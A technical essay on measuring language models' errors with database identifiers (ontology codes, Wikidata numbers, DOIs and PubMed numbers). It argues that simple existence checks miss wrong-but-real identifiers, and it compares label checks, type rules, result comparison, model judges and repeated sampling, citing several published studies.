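Early experiments suggest that models guess identifiers when many of the possible numbers are in use. In *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition*, Groza, Caufield and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find HPO terms in medical texts. They expected nonexistent identifiers but found so few that they dismissed the problem. Yet with two of their seven prompts, GPT-3.5's precision on scientific abstracts was 0.12, so 88% of the terms it reported for an abstract were not among the gold annotations. Some of those terms may have been reasonable readings of the text, but an existence check would have passed nearly all of them.

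In the published version, Groza and colleagues list six of the nonexistent identifiers, such as HP:0020115 and HP:0031966. None of the six has a number beginning with 000. Six examples prove little, but the density of real terms in the 000 block would produce this pattern, because most numbers invented there would match a real term and so would not be listed as nonexistent.

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* describes a wrong identifier that belongs to a real term. Asked in 2023 for the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) identifier of "Vascular dilatation", ChatGPT offered a term called "Arterial dilation" with the number HP:0012824. The HPO has no term by that name, and HP:0012824 is the identifier for "Severity".

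### Which identifiers models know

Hier and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the identifiers of every HPO term and of 4,023 terms from the Gene Ontology's cellular-component section, which names parts of the cell. The models received the exact name of each term, so they only had to recall the identifier.

| | HPO | Gene Ontology, cellular component |
|---|---|---|
| Right, GPT-4o | 8.8% | 17.8% |
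| Right, Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Average count of the identifier in PubMed Central | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Average count of the name in PubMed Central | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Terms that no database entry uses | 40.4% | 54.4% |

The names of HPO terms are about eight times as common in the literature as the names of cell parts in the Gene Ontology, but the models gave the correct identifier for fewer HPO terms. However, authors print the identifier itself more often for Gene Ontology terms.

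Hier and colleagues then tested nine features as predictors of a right answer. The strongest predictors were measures of exposure, mainly how often the identifier appears in PubMed Central and how often curated databases use the term to describe a disease or a protein. The length of a term's name and its depth in the hierarchy mattered little. For terms that the databases never use, only 0.3% of the answers were right in the HPO and 0.4% in the Gene Ontology. If those figures hold for GPT-4o, it answered correctly for about 15% of the remaining HPO terms and 39% of the remaining cell-part terms.

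Models also do better on kinds of identifier that appear more often in text. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (2024), GPT-4 gave the correct answer for 8% of the tested HPO identifiers, which occurred about once each in PubMed Central, and 95% of gene symbols, which occurred 11,366 times on average. But gene symbols are also readable, as with TP53 for tumor protein p53. In *From Memorization to Generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 200 pairs of names and identifiers from each vocabulary. Its accuracy on pairs outside the training data improved only for gene symbols. Learning some opaque identifiers barely helped with the others, so a model that hasn't memorized one has to guess or decline.

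Hier and colleagues found that models were more likely to answer correctly when the HPO identifier began with 000, even after adjusting for exposure. They suggest that the models split these numbers into more predictable tokens. This block of identifiers is also the dense one, so if the models' wrong answers also tend to begin with 000, most of them will be identifiers that exist.

Hier and colleagues scored each answer only as right or wrong, without separating nonexistent identifiers from those that belong to other terms, and their paper doesn't link to the answers. GPT-4o's 91% error rate could therefore correspond to almost any hallucination rate.

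### How many wrong answers exist

In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) distinguished invented identifiers from wrong ones that exist. They gave four models concept names from the whole Gene Ontology, the anatomy vocabulary Uberon, the disease classification ICD-10 and a sample of 30,000 Wikidata entries, and asked for the identifiers. For ICD-10 they tested only the shorter codes. They counted an identifier as invented if it was absent from the full knowledge base, not just from the part they tested.

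They report the share of answers that were right and the share of wrong answers that were invented. Together, these give the following split for GPT-4, assuming that every wrong answer contained an identifier:

| GPT-4 | Right | Nonexistent | Existing but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 37.5% | 18.9% | 43.6% |
| Gene Ontology | 12.7% | 6.7% | 80.6% |
| Uberon | 1.3% | 15.7% | 83.0% |
| Wikidata | 0.7% | 15.0% | 84.2% |

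GPT-4 was wrong about more than 99% of the Wikidata entries, but an existence check would have given a hallucination rate of only 15%. The check would also have ranked the knowledge bases misleadingly, because ICD-10 has the highest hallucination rate even though GPT-4 was far more accurate on it than on the others.

The density of the numbering doesn't explain these results. The Gene Ontology's 42,854 concepts fill 0.43% of the seven-digit numbers, so more than 99% of evenly spread guesses would be nonexistent, but only 7.6% of GPT-4's wrong answers were. ICD-10's codes are much denser. If a code is a letter followed by two or three digits, there are 28,600 possibilities, and the 11,494 codes in the experiment fill about 40% of them. Yet 30% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10 answers were nonexistent, about four times the share for the Gene Ontology.

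Many of the wrong answers were probably identifiers that the model had memorized and attached to the wrong names, rather than guesses at a number. Bombieri and colleagues measured the word overlap between the requested name and the name the model's identifier belongs to, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4's errors in the Gene Ontology, the average was 0.34, which suggests that it often gave the identifier of a related concept. For its errors in Wikidata, the average was 0.014, so those identifiers mostly belonged to unrelated things.

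The models also gave the same identifier for many different concepts. GPT-4 used 12,308 different identifiers for the Gene Ontology's 42,854 concepts, and Gemini 1.5 Flash used only 237 for Uberon's 15,543. On Uberon, 2% of Gemini's wrong answers were identifiers that don't exist, compared with 16% of GPT-4's. An existence check would therefore make Gemini look much better than GPT-4, although Gemini got about five concepts right and GPT-4 got about 200.

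### Density in other knowledge bases

Because Wikidata numbers its entries in sequence, its density is high up to the latest number and zero beyond it. If the latest number were 140 million, for example, Wikidata's 123 million entries would fill 88% of the numbers up to that point. If it were 160 million, they would fill 77%. Redirects from merged entries raise the density slightly if the reference set includes them.

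Whether a guessed identifier exists therefore depends heavily on its length. With a latest number of 140 million, every eight-digit guess falls in the dense part. But at most 40 million of the 900 million nine-digit numbers could be in use, so fewer than 5% of random nine-digit guesses would exist. Two models that are equally poor at recalling Wikidata identifiers could have very different hallucination rates because one of them tends to write an extra digit.

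PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so a made-up PubMed number of ordinary size is likely to belong to some article. An arXiv number combines the year and month with a running number, so a guess usually belongs to a real paper if its running number is below the month's total.

A check digit makes a wrong identifier less likely to exist. If a model picks the last digit of a SNOMED CT code, which is its check digit, at random, at least nine guesses in ten produce a code that doesn't exist, even where the maintainers have used every available number.

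The next table applies the formula to a model that guesses half the time, with its guesses spread evenly over each range:

| Range of the guesses | Density | Observed hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| HPO, any seven digits | 0.19% | 49.9% |
| SNOMED CT, random final digit | at most 10% | at least 45% |
| ICD-10, up to four characters | about 40% | about 30% |
| HPO, beginning with 000 | about 65% | about 18% |
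| Wikidata, up to an assumed latest number of 140 million | 88% | 6% |

Readable identifiers don't fit into such a table. A package name, for example, can be almost any string, so there is no natural range over which to calculate a density. The relevant measure is the share of names a model would plausibly make up that are already taken, and this changes as people register new packages.

### DOIs and PubMed numbers that lead to another paper

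References written by language models provide direct evidence of identifiers that exist but are wrong, because a reader can look up the identifier and see which paper it leads to. Many references include a PubMed number or a DOI (digital object identifier), which permanently identifies a publication.

In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on mental disorders for their study *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025). They searched by hand for each of the 176 references and found that 35 cited works that don't exist. GPT-4o had given DOIs for 33 of these. Of those DOIs, 21 (64%) led to real but unrelated articles, and 12 were invalid. A program that tested only whether a DOI exists would have passed those 21 invented references. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 64%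 figure runs from 47% to 78%.

Linardon and colleagues also found DOI errors in references to real works. Of the 135 whose DOI they could check, 51 (38%) had a wrong one. They don't report how many of the wrong DOIs led to another article.

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues ran a larger test in February and March 2026, reported in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026). They turned 70 recommendations for orthopedic surgeons into questions and put each one to ChatGPT-5 five times, which produced 2,736 references. They counted 195 references (7.1%) as fabricated, but 1,020 (37.3%) had a wrong PubMed number.

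Most references with wrong or missing PubMed numbers probably had another article's number or none at all. Bernstein and colleagues count as fabricated any reference whose PubMed number belongs to no published study. At least 825 references had a wrong or missing number but did not count as fabricated. If the graders applied the definition consistently, each of these had either another article's number or none. Bernstein and colleagues mention numbers that were off by a single digit or led to a different article in the same journal or volume, but they don't count these cases. In a sequence with few gaps, changing one digit usually gives another article's number.

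ChatGPT-5 could search the web during this test, although nobody recorded when it did. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with search always on, for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones, so familiarity still mattered with search on.

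Rao and Callison-Burch also found that sometimes a single field was wrong, and at other times the authors, title and venue were wrong together, as if the model had substituted a different paper's entry. A DOI copied with such an entry could be real and match the other fields, but still not belong to the paper the user asked for.

Misdirected identifiers also reach published work. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 hallucinated citations that the company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS. Ansari recorded a valid identifier or link that led to a different paper in 33 of them, and classed this as the main fault in 4 and an additional fault in 29. For example, a citation to an invented paper called "Mineclip" carried the arXiv number 2210.02870, which belongs to a paper with a different title and authors. The 33% is not comparable with Linardon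 and colleagues' 64%, because Ansari's total includes citations that had no identifier.

Some of these identifiers may be partly memorized instead of random. *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing*, an evaluation of a review written by ChatGPT-4, describes an invented reference on preserving boys' fertility. The reference's DOI belongs to a different article that is also about fertility preservation. A random DOI would be very unlikely to match the subject so closely.

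An identifier that points to the wrong work doesn't prove that a language model made the mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) gives the example of a 2019 report on safe exploration, which hundreds of later citations list with the same wrong arXiv number. A model or a person could have copied the number from any of them.

Studies also classify these cases differently. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, has a category called "Identifier Fabrication" that covers both invalid identifiers and ones that belong to a different work. The Lancet audit that CIDRAP describes treated a real work with a wrong identifier as an ordinary error, so the same reference would count as a fabrication in one study but not in the other.

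### Comparing and correcting the rates

Hallucination rates from different knowledge bases are not directly comparable. A 15% rate on Wikidata can come from a model that almost never gives the right identifier, as GPT-4's did, whereas the same rate on SNOMED CT is compatible with a model that is usually right. Comparing models on a single knowledge base is more reliable but can still mislead, as Gemini's repeated answers for Uberon show.

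Dividing each observed rate by 1 − d gives an estimate of f only if the errors are guesses and the researcher knows the density where those guesses fall. For the Gene Ontology, dividing GPT-4's rate of 6.7% by 1 − 0.0043 leaves it at 6.7%, although 87% of its answers were wrong. The formula doesn't account for real identifiers that the model attached to the wrong concept.

When density is high, small errors in d also change the estimate greatly. For an observed rate of 6%, the estimated share of guesses is 40% if d is 0.85, 50% if it is 0.88 and 75% if it is 0.92. At 0.95, the estimate is 120%, which is impossible. PGMR takes its URIs from the reference set, so d is effectively 1 and no correction can recover how many of its entities are wrong.

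The correction is easiest to defend for identifiers with a check digit, because d must then be between 0 and about 0.1. In Born and colleagues' study of SNOMED CT, 14.3% of GPT-5.2's codes did not exist when it was given the phrases to code. If its guesses had random final digits, between 14.3% and 15.9% of its codes were guesses, and at most 1.6% were guesses that happened to exist. Another 56% of its codes existed but disagreed with the gold annotations, so nearly all of these must have a different explanation. GPT-5.2 had probably learned the codes and applied them to the wrong phrases, or the annotations were wrong.

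For other knowledge bases, I would estimate d from the model's own errors rather than from the numbering. A researcher can take a sample of answers known to be wrong and find the share whose identifiers exist, which is 85% for GPT-4 and Wikidata. Dividing the hallucination rate by 1 − 0.85 then gives an estimated rate for all wrong answers, including misremembered identifiers as well as random guesses. The estimate holds only for the same model, the same kind of question and a reference set of about the same date. It is useful only for outputs without gold answers, because with gold answers a researcher can count the wrong identifiers directly.

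## Checks that detect wrong but existing identifiers

If a model puts Albert Einstein's identifier, `wd:Q937`, into the query about films that Sergei Eisenstein edited, an existence check passes it. Six other checks might detect the mistake:

| Check | What it needs | Result for `wd:Q937` in Eisenstein's place |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | a gold query | fails, because the gold query has Q8003 |
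| Label agreement | the name that the model meant | fails if the model meant Eisenstein |
| Type rules | the types of thing that each relation connects | passes, because Einstein is a person |
| Comparison of results | a gold query and a working database | fails, because Einstein edited no films |
| Model as judge | the question and another model call | fails if the judge knows whom Q937 refers to |
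| Repeated samples | several outputs for one question | fails only if other samples have a different number |

### Exact match

Sharma and colleagues compare the set of entities in a generated query with the set in the gold query, and do the same for relations. A query fails this test if it contains an entity that is not in the gold query. But sets have no order, so a query with the right identifiers in the wrong places can pass. For example, if the question asks for films that Eisenstein directed and another named person edited, a query that swaps the two people still has the right set of entities.

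Their stricter measure, Semantic Query Match, compares whole queries after standardizing variable names. It catches the exchanged people but ignores the order of entities within a triple. Order affects the result in SPARQL, though they say it doesn't. A query for Eisenstein's own film editor would pass as a query for films that Eisenstein edited, because the two differ only in that subject and object are reversed.

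### Label agreement

AI4Curation, a project on using AI to maintain scientific databases, recommends asking the model for both an identifier and its official label, then looking both up. This can catch wrong identifiers because a model that can't recall an entity's identifier can still write its name. In a SPARQL query, the label can go in a comment. If the model writes `wd:Q937` with the comment "Sergei Eisenstein", the checking program finds that Q937's label is "Albert Einstein" and reports a mismatch.

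This check needs no gold answer, and it catches a wrong identifier whether it belongs to another film editor or to Einstein. The Gene Ontology project's documentation describes labels used this way as checksums, because they are redundant information that exposes an error, like the check digit in a SNOMED CT code. A label is a much stronger check than a check digit, because a wrong Wikidata number rarely belongs to another entry with the same name.

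Comparing an identifier's label with the name the model wrote can't detect that the model misunderstood the question. If the model wrongly thinks the question is about Einstein and writes his identifier with his name, the two match. The check also misses a swap between entries that share a name, such as the singer and the album called "Elvis Presley". It adds nothing for package names, because the identifier is the label. Nearly all of PGMR's URIs would also pass, because PGMR finds each URI through its label.

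Programs differ in how closely the names must match. The validator for LinkML, a language for describing data formats, compares an official label with several expected names, including titles and aliases. DisMech's *Primer*, a guide for editors of a disease database, requires the exact official label and provides a second field for the editor's own wording. The stricter rule is safer here. "Eisenstein" and "Einstein" differ by only two letters, so a program that allows small spelling differences in surnames could accept the wrong person's identifier.

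### Type, domain and range rules

A type rule limits what can appear in each position of a triple. A relation's domain is the type its subject must have, and its range is the type its object must have. For "film editor", the domain is films and the range is people.

The rule would reject the album *Elvis Presley* as a film editor. It would also reject "spouse" in place of "film editor", because films don't have spouses. But it would accept Einstein, or any other person in Wikidata, as a film editor. It would also accept "director" in place of "film editor", since both relations link films to people.

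A type rule can still accept many wrong identifiers. In an example from LinkML's documentation, a field for biological processes rejects GO:0005634, a real Gene Ontology term, because it refers to the cell nucleus, which isn't a process. The same field accepts any of 29,688 other terms, so LinkML advises also checking that the label matches the identifier.

### What an ontology catches

Type rules usually come from a graph's ontology. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) measured how often such rules detect wrong answers and how often they flag right ones. The main experiment used part of UniProt, a database of proteins. Exploratory tests covered Rhea (a database of biochemical reactions), a copy of Rhea with meaningless names, a corporate graph, and a private graph of nearly a billion triples.

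The ontologies came from three sources:

- **Curated:** the ontology that the graph's maintainers publish.
- **Data-derived:** a program's list of the classes and relations that occur together at least five times in the data.
- **Model-written:** an ontology that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from a summary of the data. For UniProt there were three drafts from the ordinary summary and three from a summary with masked names, which made it harder for the model to recall the published ontology.

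Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked as agents that could query the graph before answering. Each answered 210 questions about UniProt three times. Of these answers, 3,383 included a query that the program could check, and about 15.5% of those were wrong.

Orzechowski and colleagues also injected errors into correct queries. The table shows the share of each kind that the ontologies caught, and how often the faulty query returned nothing:

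| Injected error | Number | Empty result | Curated | Data-derived | Model-written, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 2,986 | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Identifier of a different type | 6,413 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Another entity of the same type | 1,554 | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Change of meaning, such as minimum to maximum | 245 | 41.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
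| None (false alarms) | 3,630 | 0% | 15.0% | 9.7% | 1.2–1.3% |

Replacing Eisenstein with Einstein is an error of the third kind, which the ontologies almost never detected. A simple existence check would detect every error in the first row.

The study's overall detection rates are 60.1% for the curated ontology and 75.6% for the data-derived one. Both appear to exclude same-type swaps, which the study treats as a separate group. Including them would lower the rates to about 53% and 66%.

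One of the drafts from the ordinary summary flagged 25.7% of the changes of meaning and 17.2% of the same-type swaps, but it also flagged 29.4% of the correct queries. Because it flagged correct queries more often than either kind of error, its flags did not help find the errors.

The data-derived ontology had an advantage in the second row because the researchers used that ontology's list of patterns to choose the type swaps. For swaps between closely related types, the study found no clear difference between the data-derived and curated ontologies.

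On the agents' real answers, all the checks did worse:

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Model-written, masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | about 34% |
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |
| Model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |

Since 15.5% of the answers were wrong, random flags would be right 15.5% of the time. The curated ontology's flags were right only slightly more often. Its domain and range rules did no better than chance, and its small advantage came from checks for class membership and undeclared terms.

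### Why the ontology checks failed

Two annotators examined a sample of the failures from several graphs without knowing which model had given each answer. They looked at 32 correct answers that the curated ontologies had flagged, and agreed on the cause in 28 cases. In 17 of these, the query used a term that the data contained but the ontology did not declare. For example, Rhea's ontology omits four properties that its data use between 15,032 and 90,295 times each.

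In the other 11 cases, the program had treated missing information as an error. Suppose an ontology specifies that anything with a birth date is a person, and an entry has a birth date but no recorded type. Under the ontology language's rules, a program should infer that the entry is a person, but a type check reports a violation.

The annotators also examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged and agreed on the kind of error in 41. The query took a wrong path through the graph in 21 cases, had a wrong filter or scope in 13, and had a wrong entity or value in only two. Wrong entities and values were probably so rare because the agents could look up identifiers in the graph. A model that writes identifiers from memory would make this mistake far more often.

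### Comparing results

Another check runs the generated query and the gold query and compares what they return. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026), in *SPARQL-LLM*, calculate answer F1 with this formula, where T is the set of gold results and G the set of generated ones:

```
F1 = 2 × |T ∩ G| / (|T| + |G|)
```

Suppose the gold query returns six films and the model's query returns four films by another editor. If the two editors worked together on one of these films, F1 is 2 × 1 / (6 + 4), or 0.2. If the model uses Einstein's identifier instead, its query returns nothing, so F1 is 0. This check is fairer than exact match because a query written differently from the gold query can still score 1.

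The check passes a wrong identifier if the results happen to agree. For example, the answer to whether Eisenstein edited *Pulp Fiction* is still no if the query uses Einstein's identifier by mistake. Such coincidences may be common. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote queries directly for Sharma and colleagues' unknown-URI split, only 0.53% of its queries had the right set of entities, yet its answer F1 was 22 out of 100. Much of that score probably came from yes/no questions, or from cases where both queries returned nothing.

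The gold query can also be wrong. Smeros and colleagues classified their system's errors on 100 questions about DBpedia and found 11 cases where the gold query was wrong. For the question of when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, the gold query retrieves the launch date, so it contains a wrong but existing identifier. Another gold query, meant to find the most populous country, does not require the result to be a country, so it returns Mudikandam, an Indian village with a recorded population of 9.2 quintillion. The system's query includes that requirement but returns the Commonwealth of Nations, which the data wrongly describe as a country.

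A program can flag empty results without a gold query, but this check caught only 2.5% of the agents' wrong answers in the UniProt experiment.

### A model as judge

A judge model can compare the query with the question, which a type rule can't do. In the study by Orzechowski and colleagues, the judge received the question, the query, its results and the agent's answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 2,238 injected errors. Each caught at least 98% of them but also flagged 11% to 12% of the correct queries. The judge caught all 41 changes of meaning that it assessed, although with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as 7%.

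When each agent's own model judged its real answers, it caught only 40.3% of the wrong ones. Real mistakes may be subtler than injected ones, or a model that misreads a question when answering may misread it again when judging. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because both the errors and the judges differed between the injected and real cases.

When agents tried again after a flag from the judge, they corrected 40 wrong answers but made 83 right ones wrong. After flags from the curated ontology, they corrected 28 wrong answers and made 5 right ones wrong. False alarms matter less when the aim is only to measure a rate, because a researcher can check a sample by hand and adjust the rate for them.

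The judge must identify Q937 as Einstein to detect the wrong person in the Eisenstein query. This requires the same kind of recall that failed when the first model wrote the query. UniProt's relations have readable names such as `up:maximum`, so the judge may do better there than it would on Wikidata. Adding each identifier's official label to the judge's prompt would remove the need for this recall.

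### Agreement across repeated samples

A model that has memorized Eisenstein's number should write it every time, while a guess may change from one attempt to the next. Bombieri and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 concepts each from the Gene Ontology and ICD-10, using GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pythia-12B, all now old models. They measured agreement as:

```
prediction invariance = 1 − (U − 1) / (M − 1)
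```

M is the number of samples and U the number of different answers. If 11 samples contain Q8003 nine times and two other numbers once each, U is 3 and the score is 0.8. The formula ignores how often each answer occurs, so six samples with Q8003 and five with Q937 would score higher, at 0.9, although the model is much less consistent.

When the same prompt was repeated at temperatures from 0 (the least random setting) to 1, agreement among the answers had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.95 with accuracy, depending on the model and vocabulary. Asking in five languages gave correlations of 0.54 to 0.85. Repeating the prompt ten times at temperature 0 didn't help, because the models tended to repeat their answers whether right or wrong.

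These correlations are between averages for 50 groups of concepts, grouped by how often each identifier and its label appear together on the web. They show that models' answers are more consistent for the groups where they are more accurate, but not how many wrong identifiers the check would catch. The check also passes any error that a model repeats consistently, since agreement is perfect even if every sample wrongly gives Q937.

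### Package Utility

For some tasks, several identifiers are useful and no single list is correct. Package Utility (PU), the second score that Djire and colleagues calculate alongside the hallucination rate, is meant for this case. If G is the set of packages that the model names and R a reference set of relevant ones, then:

```
precision = |G ∩ R| / |G|
recall    = |G ∩ R| / |R|
PU        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
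```

If a model outputs four package names and two are among the five in R, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and PU is 44%. Invented and irrelevant packages lower precision, and missing ones lower recall.

The weakness is in how R is chosen. Each task comes from one package's description, and R contains that package and the k − 1 others whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings, so Djire and colleagues call the score a "semantic proxy". Packages with similar descriptions are often substitutes. If the task comes from a library for web requests, R may be full of other such libraries, although a developer needs only one. A model that names only the original package scores 100% when k is 1 but 18% when k is 10. A package that does a different but necessary part of the task may also count as irrelevant.

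Increasing k from 1 to 10 cut average recall from 23.4% to 2.7% and PU from 15.5% to 4.3%, although the models' answers did not change. Djire and colleagues also tried a reference set made of the packages that the same model used when it wrote code for the task. Average PU rose to 21.0%, but this score partly measures how consistent the model's answers are with its own code.

The comparison between methods was more stable. Greedy decoding had the highest PU with all five reference sets. The score is therefore more informative for comparing methods on the same tasks than for measuring usefulness in absolute terms.

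### Acceptable alternatives

A common objection to gold answers is that they penalize reasonable alternatives. DisMech warns its editors that an ontology often has only a broader term than the one they want. Even when a specific code exists, a broader one may be true and good enough for the purpose, but exact match marks it as wrong, just like a code for an unrelated disease.

Hierarchical credit is one answer to this objection. The program adds to each code all the broader codes above it, then compares the two sets with the F1 formula. Suppose the gold code is persistent asthma, and the codes above it are asthma, lung disease and disease:

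| Model's answer | Codes in its set | Shared with the gold set | Exact match | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent asthma | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Asthma | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |

The broader code gets most of the credit, which seems fair. But the code for pneumonia gets more than half when the correct diagnosis is asthma, because the two share the upper levels of the hierarchy. The method makes little sense for identifiers of people, since Einstein's identifier would get some credit when the correct one is Eisenstein's, just because both are human.

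Hierarchical credit is useful as a second score, but it shouldn't replace exact match. Alternatively, annotators can list every acceptable code for each item, which takes more work but keeps the distinction between right and wrong codes clear.

### Four numbers to report together

If each question needs one identifier, every answer is nonexistent, existing but wrong, right, or missing. The four shares add up to 100%. These three hypothetical models show why a report needs all of them:

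| Model | Nonexistent | Existing but wrong | Right | Not answered | Nonexistent share of identifiers written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 55% | 40% | 0% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 75% | 5% | 10.5% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 8% | 90% | 10% |

Model A has the lowest hallucination rate, but model B is right almost twice as often. Models B and C have similar hallucination rates, though model C rarely answers.

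An output with several identifiers needs a rule for mixed cases. The simplest rule classifies the output as "nonexistent" if any of its identifiers doesn't exist, "existing but wrong" if all exist but at least one is wrong, and "right" only if all are right. For a list of clinical codes, it makes more sense to classify each phrase that needs a code and to count codes given to other phrases separately. The researcher also has to decide how to classify retired identifiers, and could count one as right if it redirects to the correct entry.

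Declining to answer is sometimes correct. Sharma and colleagues removed entities from PGMR's memory to make questions unanswerable, then measured refusal accuracy, the share of those questions that the system declined to answer. A study that includes unanswerable questions should report them separately from answerable ones, so that a justified refusal isn't counted as a failure.

Without gold answers, a program can directly count only the nonexistent and missing identifiers. To estimate the shares that are correct and that exist but are wrong, a researcher can check a random sample of the existing identifiers by hand. The sample should include identifiers that passed the label check, because a model that misinterprets the question can output a matching name and identifier for the wrong person.
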